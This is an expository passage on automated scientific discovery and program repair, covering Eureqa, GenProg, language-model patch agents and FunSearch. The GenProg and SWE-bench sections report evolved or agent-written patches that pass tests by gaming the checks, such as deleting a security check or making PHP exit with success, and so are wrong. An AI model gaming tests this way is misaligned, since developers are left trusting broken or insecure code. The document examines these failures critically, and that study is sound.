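Schmidt and Lipson claimed that their program had found these laws without any prior knowledge of physics. Christopher Hillar, a mathematician, and Friedrich Sommer, a neuroscientist, disagreed. As Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, point out, the published score changes when there are more than two variables. The procedure then treats x and y as changing together, and uses the measured ratio dx/dy to calculate the formula's own prediction:

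```
A = ∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x × (dx/dy)
B = ∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y × (dy/dx)

predicted ratio = A/B
```

Multiplying B by dx/dy gives A, so A/B equals the measured dx/dy for any formula, and every formula gets a perfect score. Schmidt and Lipson had worked through this cancellation for the double pendulum's energy and thought it confirmed that the method was right.

A score that rates all formulas equally can't guide a search, so the actual runs must have used a different one. Hillar and Sommer think it probably kept the plain version from the circle example, with a choice of sign. For a position x, a velocity v and an acceleration a, a perfect formula then satisfies

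```
v × ∂f/∂x + a × ∂f/∂v = 0
```

When they tried this version on Schmidt and Lipson's data for a weight on springs, the energy formula scored best. They noted that the condition follows from Hamilton's equations, a standard formulation of mechanics. With the opposite sign, it amounts to Newton's second law for many simple systems. They concluded that the score had physics built into it.

This is only partly convincing. With one position and one velocity, the condition only means that f doesn't change over time, and someone who knew no mechanics could have written it down. The choice of sign is better evidence for their view, because people have little reason to look for kinetic minus potential energy unless they have learned that it's useful. Physics also entered through the choice of data. Schmidt and Lipson report that supplying velocities steers the search towards energy laws, and supplying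 accelerations towards equations of motion.

The reconstructed score also doesn't fully account for the double pendulum. The pendulum's kinetic energy includes a term that multiplies the two arms' speeds, so even the correct energy formula fails the condition for each arm separately. It therefore remains unclear exactly which score was used to find the formula. *Science* rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. They had raised the matter earlier, in *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and Schmidt had written a rebuttal.

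The double-pendulum formula itself is safe, since mechanics confirms it independently. Nobody had a theory of this kind for the bacterium.

### Süel's two equations

Schmidt and Lipson made Eureqa available for free, and scientists began to send them data. One was Gürol Süel, a biologist at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, who had tracked how the levels of substances rose and fell inside single bacterial cells. He wanted to know what rules connected them.

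According to Vanderbilt University's *Robot biologist solves complex problem from scratch*, Süel told Lipson and Schmidt that Eureqa's first equations made no sense. They realised that they had given the program sines and cosines, which were irrelevant to the cell, but no time delays. Delays matter because a cell needs time to make a protein after the gene for it switches on. With delays included, Eureqa found equations that were simpler than the ones Süel had derived himself, but he replied that he didn't know how to interpret them.

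In Radiolab's *Limits of Science* (2010), Süel said there were two equations, and Lipson said they matched the data and also explained new data. But the team could not say why the equations worked. Süel recalled that the researchers had thought they understood the equations, then decided that perhaps they didn't, though he believed they were close. Lipson said the team couldn't publish because a paper can't just present an equation without explaining it.

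The evidence for this story is thin. It comes from interviews and magazine articles from around 2010 to 2012, none of which gives the equations, the quantities in them or their accuracy. "New data" could mean more cells grown in the same way, or a different experiment, which would be a much harder test. Radiolab is also not fully reliable on details. It told listeners that F = ma had been found from the double pendulum's data, but Schmidt and Lipson reported an energy law for that system and found Newton's second law only in simpler ones.

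In the last known news, from Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Rise of the Machines*, Lipson said that they had struggled with the equations for three years and that he might just have found the answer, but he didn't say what it was. Neither the equations nor an interpretation appears to have been published since, though a publication could have come out without mentioning Eureqa.

An invented example shows how even a simple equation can leave a biologist unsure. Suppose a program finds this rule for two proteins, A and B:

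```
change in A per minute = 3 × (B twenty minutes ago) − 0.1 × A
```

The last term probably means that the cell loses a tenth of its A every minute. The first term suggests that B causes the cell to make A, with a delay. But B might act directly or through a protein C that nobody measured, or something else might raise B and then A. The equation predicts A equally well in all three cases. If the biologist removed B from the cell, A would disappear in the first two cases and might not change in the third. Süel's equations may have been even harder to interpret, with terms that didn't correspond to any process he knew.

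John Wikswo, a Vanderbilt University physicist who worked with Lipson, was less worried. He argued that such equations would let scientists control biological systems, and so develop better drugs, even if they couldn't completely explain them. This is plausible as long as the cell stays in conditions like those in the data, but a drug is meant to push a cell into a different state, where the equations might no longer hold.

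Success on some new data doesn't remove the doubt. *Physics by numbers* (Ball, 2009), a science writer's commentary on Schmidt and Lipson's method, contrasts Kepler's laws of planetary motion with the Titius–Bode rule, an arithmetical pattern in the planets' distances from the Sun. Kepler's third law had no explanation for almost 70 years, until Newton derived it from gravity. The Titius–Bode rule put the next planet beyond Saturn at 19.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Uranus was later found at 19.2. But it put the one after that at 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1. Many astronomers now dismiss the rule as numerology. Before Newton's derivation and the discovery of Neptune, no one could have told from the fit alone which formula would last.

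### A cell model with a known answer

Lipson's group also tested Eureqa on a biological problem whose answer was known. *Automated refinement and inference of analytical models for metabolic networks* (Schmidt, Vallabhajosyula and colleagues, 2011) used glycolysis, the process by which cells break down sugar for energy. In yeast without oxygen, the amounts of the chemicals involved can rise and fall rhythmically, and biologists already had a seven-equation model of this. The group generated data from that model instead of measuring real yeast, and added 10 percent random error to make the data more realistic.

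Eureqa produced seven equations nearly identical to the originals. Jerry Jenkins, who knew the model, looked first for a term for how one molecule limits sugar transport, because it is very hard to estimate in practice. He told Science News that they had "nailed it". *Automated Probing and Inference of Analytical Models for Metabolic Network Dynamics*, a conference abstract about the project, reports that the computation took several hours. Schmidt and colleagues also found a conserved quantity in the model.

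Biochemists can read such equations because they built them from known processes. *Efficient Inference of Parsimonious Phenomenological Models of Cellular Dynamics* prints a standard seven-equation model of glycolysis. With G for glucose and A for ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, its first equation is

```
change in G per minute = 2.5 − 100 G A / (1 + (A/0.52)⁴)
```

Glucose enters at a constant rate of 2.5, and the cell uses it at a rate that depends on both glucose and ATP. The cell has to spend some ATP to start breaking down glucose, so when ATP is low, more of it speeds the process up. Above about 0.4 units of ATP, the fourth-power term dominates and more ATP slows the process down. This makes sense, since a cell with plenty of energy has less need to break down glucose.

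The test shows that Eureqa can recover a fairly complicated set of equations from data that those equations generated. But Süel's data came from a bacterium with thousands of interacting parts, most of which he had not measured, and there may be no exact pair of equations for the few he did measure.

### Strogatz and Süel on the end of insight

The mathematician Steven Strogatz, a colleague of Lipson's at Cornell, saw the Süel equations as a sign of a broader problem. He had worried since 2006 about mathematical proofs that depend on enormous computer calculations. According to Horgan's *The End of Insight*, Strogatz wrote that people could still find out what was true but were less and less able to understand why, and he expected the problem to spread to physics, biology and the social sciences.

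He told Radiolab that this was because people have limited memories and are bad at thinking about many interacting things. He thought these limits explained why people could put a person on the moon but not understand the common cold. He said that if computers find the answers anyway, people will become bystanders who listen to an oracle, and that there might be "only a moment" in which humans could know why things are true.

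Süel was less pessimistic. He replied that simple principles would eventually describe even the most complicated processes, and that he was happy to find them together with a machine.

The equations for the cell don't fit Strogatz's argument very well. There were only two, few enough for a person to think about. The difficulty was connecting them to what biologists knew about the cell, and more knowledge of the cell might solve it. Simple laws have also described complicated things before. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, yet one short equation relates its pressure, volume and temperature. Physicists used that equation long before they could explain it by the motion of molecules.

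But a gas is an easy case because its molecules are nearly all alike and their differences average out, whereas the parts of a cell do different jobs. Wikswo estimated that an accurate model of a single mammalian cell might need between 100,000 and a million equations. A person could perhaps understand any one of them, but not what all of them do together. Süel offered no argument that simple principles exist for such a system, and he conceded to his interviewers that he had "a positive outlook".

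In a later case, researchers could interpret the equation their program found, as Süel would have hoped. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* describes how Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo used their own symbolic regression program to study what makes cells divide. Within minutes it returned a short equation based on a cell's size multiplied by how hard its neighbours squeeze it. The equation predicted the time of division ten times more accurately than size alone. The product has units of energy, so the researchers could say what it measured. They too expected reviewers to reject a result from an algorithm, so they tested hundreds of pairs of variables by hand, got the same answer, and reported it in 2018 without mentioning the program.

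Strogatz later suggested, in 2018, that people might program machines to explain their reasoning, which would start a new era of insight. He still expected machines to eventually move beyond what humans could understand.

### When noise hides the law

Süel's hope also depends on whether data are enough to identify the right principles. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo built their program because Eureqa sometimes gave them a completely different formula when the data changed slightly. If that happened with Süel's measurements, his team may have spent three years trying to interpret one of several formulas that fitted about equally well.

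Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's program compares formulas by how much they compress the data, and takes into account which kinds of formula are common in Wikipedia. To their dismay, it too sometimes found several equally good formulas. In work that Quanta Magazine reported in 2022, they generated data from known equations and added different amounts of noise. The program could always recover the true equation until the noise reached a certain level, beyond which it never could. They argue that no other method or person could do better with the same data, because they have proved that their program finds the best formula.

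That proof concerns one set of data and one view of which formulas are likely. A biologist who knows that a cell can't perform some reaction can rule out formulas that the program has to consider, and a better experiment can change the data. For example, a search for the law of a single pendulum has to distinguish θ from sin θ. At an angle of 6 degrees they differ by only 0.2 percent, so measurements with errors of 1 percent would hardly help. At 40 degrees they differ by almost 9 percent, and Schmidt and Lipson's search found the sine and cosine terms only when the data included swings of roughly that size.

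Noise is especially harmful when a method has to work out rates of change. If someone measures a position every hundredth of a second with a typical error of 1 millimetre, the speeds calculated from neighbouring measurements are typically wrong by 14 centimetres per second. Schmidt and Lipson smoothed their data to reduce such errors. Sales-Pardo and others have since developed a version of symbolic regression that uses integrals, for data that are both scarce and noisy. *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes this method.

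Sun, Kičiatovas and colleagues (2026) note in *Discovering data‐driven microbial growth models with symbolic regression* that many models of bacterial population growth, based on different theories, can fit the same observations. They developed a method that proposes growth models from the data alone and tested it on measurements of *E. coli*.

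## Evolved bug fixes that passed their tests and were wrong

Süel's two equations were simple, but nobody could say what they meant. Around the same time, a system called GenProg evolved bug fixes that were much easier to follow, because they were ordinary statements in the programming language C. Most of the fixes were wrong even though they had passed their tests, and a programmer who read them carefully could often see why.

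### How GenProg breeds a patch

GenProg starts with a faulty program and a collection of tests, called a test suite. Most of the tests already pass and show what the program must keep doing, while at least one fails because of the bug. GenProg then searches for a patch, a set of changes to the program, that makes all the tests pass.

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) evolved patches rather than complete programs, because a population of complete programs often didn't fit in memory. Each patch was a list of edits that could delete a statement, insert a copy of another statement before it, or replace it with a copy of another statement. An earlier version could also swap two statements, but swaps had been up to ten times less successful. The copies came only from the same program, on the theory that a program that lacks a check in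 one place may have a suitable one elsewhere.

GenProg aimed its edits at statements that run during the failing tests. It gave statements that run only during failing tests ten times the weight of statements that also run during passing tests. Crossover joined the edit lists of two parents and dropped each edit with a probability of one half. A patch's score was the number of tests it passed, with the originally failing tests counted double.

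After a patch had passed every test, an optional last step removed any edits that weren't needed to pass. This step can remove an edit that matters only in situations the tests don't cover, as can the trial deletions that shortened evolved Push programs.

### Fifty-five repairs for $403

The group tried GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs, which together had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. To avoid choosing easy cases, they searched the programs' histories for revisions in which programmers had made a failing test pass. They ran ten GenProg searches per bug, each with 40 patches and at most ten generations, and reported repairs for 55 of the bugs.

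The rented computers cost $403 in all, or $7.32 per repair, and a successful repair took 96 minutes on average. For comparison, an online backup company had paid outside programmers an average of $17 for each nontrivial fix. The work won a bronze award for results that compete with those of people, according to SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair* (2012).

When the group let all the searches run to the end, they got 318 different patches. They wrote that they had not inspected all of them by hand and that programmers would have to check any patch before using it. They did compare two patches with the human repairs. One concerned how Python handles the two-digit year 70. The developers had removed 17 lines of special processing. GenProg's patch was correct and removed the same lines, but it left behind an empty table and an unused setting.

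### Plausible patches and correct ones

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined published patches from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair searches at random instead of evolving its patches, and AE tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice.

Qi and colleagues called a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it removes the bug. All the patches should have been plausible, because the systems were supposed to accept only plausible ones.

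| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible, but equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

The last column includes a few correct patches, since deleting code is sometimes the right repair. GenProg produced a plausible patch for 18 of the 55 bugs and a correct one for 2.

The implausible patches passed because the testing setup was faulty. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 normally means nothing went wrong. For libtiff, a set of image-processing tools, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only this code, without checking the image. As a result, 137 of the 155 patches GenProg accepted for libtiff were implausible.

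The tests for PHP, a programming language, had a stranger fault. The script that checked the results was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version. A patch could therefore pass by breaking the script that was supposed to judge it. In the slides for their conference talk, Qi and colleagues printed a patch that GenProg had accepted:

```
main(){ exit(0); }
```

With this patch, PHP stops as soon as it starts and reports success. Of GenProg's 167 patches for PHP, 138 were implausible.

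Deciding whether a plausible patch is correct takes more judgement. Qi and colleagues studied each one in context and compared it with the developers' repair. For every patch they called incorrect, they supplied a test that the patched program fails and the developers' version passes. Two of the researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, were building competing repair systems, so it matters that a sceptic can run the tests instead of relying on their opinion.

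### A safety check that no test needed

One of the bugs was in a check that protects libtiff against integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space the computer has set aside for it. Suppose a file is labelled as containing N entries of 8 bytes each. The program calculates 8N with 32-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 4,294,967,295. If N is 536,870,913, the result is 8, so the program reserves 8 bytes of memory, starts copying more than four billion bytes into it, and overwrites the memory that follows. An attacker who carefully prepares such a file may be able to take over the computer.

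The purpose of an overflow check is to reject such a file first. In outline, GenProg's patch did this, where a minus sign marks a deleted line:

```
- if (the size has overflowed)
-     reject the file;
```

The check in libtiff mistakenly rejected some files it should have accepted. The failing test included such a file, but no test included a file that the check should reject, so deleting the check made all the tests pass. The deletion also reopened a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff that let remote attackers run their own code.

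Most of GenProg's other plausible patches passed in a similar way. Often the failing test was the only one that used a particular feature, so removing part of the feature made that test pass without causing any others to fail. One patch left PHP unable to store whole numbers in a common kind of table. Programmers can manage with a limited test suite because they know what a feature is for and want to keep it, but GenProg evaluated patches using only the tests.

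Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, for example by deleting a statement or making a function return early. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, at least as good a result as any of the other systems achieved. It never had more than 1,700 candidate patches to try for a bug. On this benchmark, evolution had no advantage over trying deletions one after another. Qi and colleagues didn't recommend Kali for repairs either, but they found that its patches often pointed to the exact lines a programmer needed to change.

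Better tests would have ruled out the wrong patches, but they didn't help GenProg find correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and repeated the runs that had produced them. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it found none.

They offered two possible reasons. Deleting and copying whole statements may not be enough to correctly repair most of these bugs. The score also gave the search very little direction, because most bugs had only one failing test. With 100 passing tests and one failing test that counts double, the unpatched program scores 100 and a plausible patch scores 102, but a half-finished repair scores no more than the unpatched program.

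### A study of readers

In *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (2012), Fry, Landau and Weimer studied how well people could work with GenProg's patches. Westley Weimer also helped develop GenProg. The participants were 27 fourth-year undergraduates, 14 graduate students and 116 people hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The analysis included only the 102 who scored above a minimum.

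Each participant saw 23 code excerpts of about 50 lines and answered one question about each, such as what value a variable has on a certain line, or what conditions must hold for the program to reach that line. Some excerpts showed the original faulty code, and others showed it after a person or GenProg had repaired it. Some of GenProg's patches came with automatically generated comments describing the change, and the human patches came with the programmers' own notes.

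The kind of patch did not significantly affect the share of correct answers, but it did affect how long they took. Compared with the faulty code, correct answers took 20.9 percent longer for human patches that the developers had kept, and 10.6 percent less time for GenProg's patches with comments. This difference was only just significant (p < 0.048), and GenProg's patches saved no time without the comments. Fry and colleagues concluded that machine patches with comments were at least as easy to maintain as human ones.

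This result has less flattering explanations. The questions were about what the code now did, and the generated comments described exactly that, so they may have helped more than a programmer's note on why the change was needed. Qi and colleagues pointed out that the result is less surprising if most of the patches simply delete something.

The study did not ask whether the patches were right. Fry and colleagues treated them as correct because they had passed their tests, and printed one that plainly isn't. The bug was in a PHP function that compares two pieces of text. It could treat "abc" and "abcde" as equal because it stopped at the end of the shorter one. A developer fixed this by deleting the three lines that cut the comparison short. GenProg changed a different function, which trims unwanted characters, such as spaces, from the ends of a text. Slightly simplified, it did this:

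```
before:
    if (mode & 2) {
        for (i = len - 1; i >= 0; i--) {
            if (mask[c[i]])
                len--;
            else
                break;
        }
    }

after:
    len--;
    if (mode & 2) {
        for (i = len - 1; i >= 0; i--) {
            break;
        }
    }
```

The variable `len` is the length of the text, `len--` reduces it by one, and `mask` marks the unwanted characters. The original code removes unwanted characters from the end of the text until it reaches one that should stay. The patched code removes exactly one character, whatever it is, and its loop does nothing. Trimming "hello" now gives "hell", and trimming "hello" followed by three spaces leaves two of the spaces.

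Fry and colleagues called the two patches equivalent in functional correctness, because both had passed the test for the bug and PHP's 8,471 other tests. They don't explain how a change to trimming could repair a comparison. It may not have done so, since the script that checked the results also ran on the patched PHP, and broken trimming could have made its verdict wrong. Participants answered questions about what the code did 6.05 percent more accurately with the evolved patch than with the original code, and 0.25 percent less accurately with the developer's patch. Nobody asked them whether a trimming function should cut a letter off every word.

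Qi and colleagues questioned the relevance of a readability study that failed to reveal such obvious errors. The criticism is fair, but the patches' readability was still valuable, because a programmer who knows what trimming is for can find the fault in this patch within a minute or two. Koza's spiral formula also failed on new points, but no one could have found those points by reading it.

### Replies and new habits

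Claire Le Goues, the first author of the 2012 article, told Qi and colleagues that libtiff's own developers had written the scripts that checked only exit codes. The GenProg group had still relied on those scripts when it counted the repairs. Qi and colleagues understood that the group knew about the errors and was correcting them. By the time they submitted their article, a crash in PHP no longer counted as a pass, but the patched PHP still ran its own tests. GenProg's project page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, gives the result as 55 bugs out of 105.

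Other researchers also began to check patches for correctness by hand. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) tested repair systems, including GenProg and Kali, on bugs in Java programs. According to Qi and colleagues, only 8 of the 42 plausible patches examined in that study were undoubtedly correct. Another approach is to judge finished patches with a second set of tests withheld from the repair system. Judged this way, patches by novice programmers also fit the original tests too closely, so the problem isn't limited to machines. In 2025 Qi and colleagues presented their article again as a "most influential paper" of the conference where it first appeared.

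### Patches written by language models

Language-model agents now write patches by reading a description of the bug, exploring the program's files, changing the code, running tests and revising their work. Unlike GenProg, they don't breed a population of patches, and they can write new code instead of only copying existing statements. But the usual benchmarks score their patches much as the GenProg group did. SWE-bench, for example, takes problems from real software projects and counts a problem as solved if the patched program passes a set of tests.

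Some of these patches also pass their tests but are wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports two earlier checks. In the first, someone reviewed 251 patches by an agent based on GPT-4 and found that 32 of them (12.75 percent) had passed the tests but were incorrect. The second covered three systems, which *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) identifies as CodeStory, Learn-By-Interact and OpenHands. On average, 7.8 percent of their patches that passed were incorrect, and had passed because of a flaw in how the benchmark validated patches.

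These rates are far lower than GenProg's, where 105 of the 110 plausible patches were wrong. But the bugs and tests were different, so the figures don't measure how much better the newer method is. The agents in the two checks also date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may have different rates. People write incorrect patches too. Le Goues and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 operating system fixes in which 14 to 24 percent of the human patches were incorrect.

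Agents often write their own tests to decide whether a patch is finished. Researchers have usually assessed such tests by checking that they fail on the faulty program and pass on one known repair. A test that does both could still accept a wrong patch, or reject a correct one that solves the problem differently. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore runs agents' tests on various correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks. It reports that tests can be good at rejecting incorrect patches and still be unreliable, presumably because some also reject correct ones.

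Wrong patches that pass their tests can also lead later models to write more wrong patches. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) points out that developers increasingly train models on agents' successful attempts, and that success usually means passing the supplied tests. If a patch blocks the one attack in the tests but leaves the security hole open, it enters the training data as a good example.

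## Programs evolved with language models: readable code, unexplained results

Agents that write patches usually revise one patch at a time, but other systems use a language model to evolve a population of scored programs, as in Koza's runs. The best-known early example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2023. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) note in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that FunSearch can be considered genetic programming in which a language model performs crossover and mutation.

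### A language model in place of crossover

A FunSearch user supplies a scoring program and a skeleton, which is a working program with one function left for evolution to improve. At each step, the system draws two versions of this function from its population, puts the lower-scoring one first, and adds the heading of a third version for the language model to complete. FunSearch runs the new version, discards it if it takes too long or gives invalid output, and otherwise adds it to the population with its score.

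FunSearch divides its population of programs into separate "islands". Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. It does not train the language model during the run. For the published results, FunSearch took about a million samples from Codey, a fast model trained on code.

These changes should reduce idle code. Koza's crossover cut programs at random points, so idle code protected the working parts. A language model writes a whole new function, usually in the style of the human code it was trained on, so there is much less need for that protection. FunSearch also mildly favors short programs. It groups programs with identical scores on every test input and samples the shorter ones in each group more often. Unlike an ordinary size penalty, this can't make a worse program beat a better one.

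Evolved programs still sometimes contain code that has no effect, and that code may now come with comments. *QUBE* (2024) prints a scoring function from a later system that adds and multiplies by a series of large constants. Just before the end, it multiplies the score by 1.45, a step labeled in a comment as a "final improvement". The score is used only to rank options, so multiplying every score by 1.45 doesn't change the ranking.

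### Learning something from the code

In one FunSearch experiment, on the cap set problem, reading the evolved code led to a better result. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be.

FunSearch evolved a function that builds a cap set of 512 lists of eight numbers, larger than any found before, although only 4 of 140 runs produced such a function. The result is easy to check completely because any two lists determine the third that would complete a forbidden trio. A computer only has to go through 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third list is never in the set.

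The researchers learned more from a related problem about sets that show how to combine small cap sets into large ones. An evolved function built such a set from lists of 12 numbers. When they read its code, they noticed that it handled the 12 positions in four groups of three. They checked the set and found that rotating the three numbers within any group, in every list, left the set unchanged. This symmetry would have been hard to spot in a printout of the set's 792 lists.

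Next, they told FunSearch to look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. The search space became much smaller, so the system could handle longer lists. Mathematicians measure how fast cap sets grow by a number that they knew to be at least 2.2180. The first evolved set raised this bound to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202. (The upper bound is 2.756, so the exact value is still far from settled.)

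### A rule for packing bins

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also claimed more broadly that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable. They meant that the programs are clearly easier to understand than a list of numbers, which is a weak standard. Other researchers have since examined this claim closely for bin packing.

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before the next arrives. All the bins hold the same amount, and the aim is to use as few as possible. A common method, called best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

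For bins that hold 150 and whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, all equally likely, FunSearch evolved the rule below. It scores every bin that has room, including empty ones, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the first of them if there is a tie. Apart from the shorthand `left` for the space that would remain, the tests and scores are as they evolved:

```
left = bin - item
if   left <= 2:    return 4
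elif left <= 3:    return 3
elif left <= 5:    return 2
elif left <= 7:    return 1
elif left <= 9:    return 0.9
elif left <= 12:   return 0.95
elif left <= 15:   return 0.97
elif left <= 18:   return 0.98
elif left <= 20:   return 0.98
elif left <= 21:   return 0.98
else:              return 0.99
```

Suppose items of 90, 45, 60 and 100 arrive:

| Item | Best fit | Space left | Evolved rule | Space left |
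|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | bin 1 | 60 | bin 1 | 60 |
| 45 | bin 1 | 15 | bin 2 | 105 |
| 60 | bin 2 | 90 | bin 1 | 0 |
| 100 | bin 3 | 50 | bin 2 | 5 |

The two methods first differ on the second item, which best fit puts in bin 1. Under the rule, putting it in bin 1 would leave a space of 15, which scores 0.97. Putting it in an empty bin would leave 105, which scores 0.99, so the rule opens bin 2. The next item then fills bin 1 exactly and the last one nearly fills bin 2, whereas best fit needs a third bin.

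This is because no item is smaller than 20, so a gap of 15 can never be filled. The evolved rule closes a bin only when it wastes at most 7. Otherwise it leaves at least 22, enough for another item. This helps only if a better match comes later. If the items had stopped after the second one, the rule would have used two bins where one was enough.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already outlined this strategy. Herrmann and Pallez (2025) give the details in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*. They found that the rule used 2 percent fewer bins than best fit on average with 500 items, but did worse with fewer than about 90 items.

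They also found unnecessary code. Six lines assign scores between 0.9 and 0.98 to bins that would have between 8 and 21 left. An empty bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so the program never chooses these bins, and the differences between their scores have no effect. Five of the six lines can be removed, but the sixth must stay because without it these bins would also score 0.99 and could win a tie.

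### A rule that took experiments to understand

FunSearch evolved another rule for bins that hold 100 and sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve that here puts about four fifths of the items between 20 and 60. The rule is much shorter:

```
score  = (bins - max(bins))**2 / item + bins**2 / item**2
score += bins**2 / item**3
score[bins > item] = -score[bins > item]
score[1:] -= score[:-1]
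```

`bins` lists the space left in each bin. The first two lines give each bin a number, generally higher for fuller bins. The third line makes the number negative unless the item fits exactly. If the program stopped there, it would nearly always choose an exact fit or, if there is none, an empty bin.

The last line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Here is what happens to an item of 40 when the same bins stand in two different orders:

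```
space left      50      45      70     100 (empty)
score        -64.1   -12.8    51.3    19.2

space left      50      70      45     100 (empty)
score        -64.1    38.5   -51.3    70.5
```

With the bins in the first order, the item goes into the bin with 70 left, but in the second order it goes into the empty bin, although the available space is the same. Each operation is simple, yet it is hard to see why anyone would want the order of the bins to matter. *Ballad* (2026) reprints the rule and describes its last line as smoothing, but taking differences between neighbouring numbers usually makes a list rougher.

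Herrmann and Pallez say they could interpret this rule's code only as far as the last line. So they ran it on 50,000 items and compared each choice with worst fit, which puts the item into the emptiest open bin. The two usually agreed, except that the evolved rule often opened a new bin when worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20. From this they described the rule approximately. It takes an exact fit if there is one, otherwise uses the emptiest open bin if that leaves a gap of more than 20, and otherwise opens a new bin.

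This description is useful but inexact. In the second order above, following it would put the item into the bin with 70 left, whereas the real rule opens a new bin. The number 20 also appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez point out that they could have learned as much without ever seeing the code. They had a similar problem with a rule from Evolution of Heuristics, a system that evolves a plain-language description along with each program.

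The description did lead them to a better rule, which has two thresholds, a and b. If placing the item would leave at most a units of space in some bin, the rule uses the fullest such bin. Otherwise, it uses a bin that would have at least b units left, or opens a new one if there is none. With a = 5 and b = 24, this used 0.71 percent fewer bins than FunSearch's rule for item sizes from 20 to 100. With a = 1 and b = 21, it used 0.12 percent fewer than the Weibull rule. The second margin is tiny, and they chose the thresholds separately for each kind of data, but finding them took minutes on a laptop.

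The two-threshold rule is also easier to reason about. For example, someone who understands it can predict, without running it, that the version with a = 5 and b = 24 will pack a long series of items of size 1 badly. If each bin holds 150, the rule stops filling it at 126, because one more item would leave 23 units of space, which is more than a but less than b. It therefore needs about 19 percent more bins than necessary.

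Herrmann and Pallez concluded that FunSearch had optimised bin packing by trial and error and hadn't contributed an insight. That seems right for the Weibull rule but a little harsh for the other one, whose two important thresholds, 7 and 21, are plain to see in the code. They add that, as far as they know, nobody had studied these particular kinds of data before, so the evolved rules didn't settle a long-standing question. They also concede that knowing from the start that something could beat best fit may have helped them.

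### Bins of other sizes

Both rules still work well on the kinds of data they were evolved for. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) retested the Weibull rule on lists of 5,000 items, where it used 0.69 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, against 4.14 percent for best fit. They then ran ten methods on 6,064 problems from 12 other collections, with different bin and item sizes. Best fit came first, using 5.85 percent more bins than the minimum on average, and the Weibull rule came last, using 113 percent more.

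The rule for sizes from 20 to 100 came second, probably because it often falls back on an old method rather than because its own strategy carries over. Many of the bins in these collections hold 1,000 or more. Most placements in such large bins leave more than 21 free, so the rule usually takes the first bin with room, a method as old as best fit. Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the evolved rules by adjusting their constants, but this made little difference for these two over the whole collection.

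Newer systems address some of these problems. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) evolves packing rules together with programs that generate test problems, much as Hillis evolved sorting networks with parasites. Its prompt tells the language model to use ratios instead of fixed thresholds, so that the rules don't depend on bin size.

*Dream-COP* (2026) prints a packing rule that comes with a reason. The language model GPT-6-Luna wrote it for Weibull data, and its comments explain that later items will typically have a size near 45, so the rule should avoid smaller gaps. For a gap between 0 and 45, the score is

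```
-gap - 135 * ((45 - gap) / 45)**2
```

A larger gap scores the negative of its size, and an exact fit scores 100. On 30 test problems, the rule used 1.2 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum.

A reader can check the comment against the formula. The formula does penalize small gaps, but among inexact fits it scores a gap of 37.5 highest, because its first term still rewards full bins. Suppose bins hold 100 and an empty bin is always available. Putting an item of 40 in the empty bin leaves a gap of 60 and scores −60. A partly filled bin scores higher than that if the item would leave a gap of 21, but not if it would leave 20. For this item, the cutoff is nearly the same as the one Herrmann and Pallez found by experiment in the Weibull rule, but here a few lines of arithmetic are enough to find it. The cutoff rises with the size of the item, from about 17 for an item of 30 to about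 26 for an item of 50.

### AlphaEvolve and the forty-eight multiplications

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, its successor to FunSearch, in 2025. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes the same basic cycle, in which language models propose changes to programs, a scoring function evaluates the resulting programs, and the best go back into the population. But AlphaEvolve can work on a whole codebase instead of one function in a skeleton.

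Others have built open versions of AlphaEvolve, such as OpenEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), reports results at least as good as AlphaEvolve's on five of nine test problems. TTT-Discover also adjusts the language model itself to each problem.

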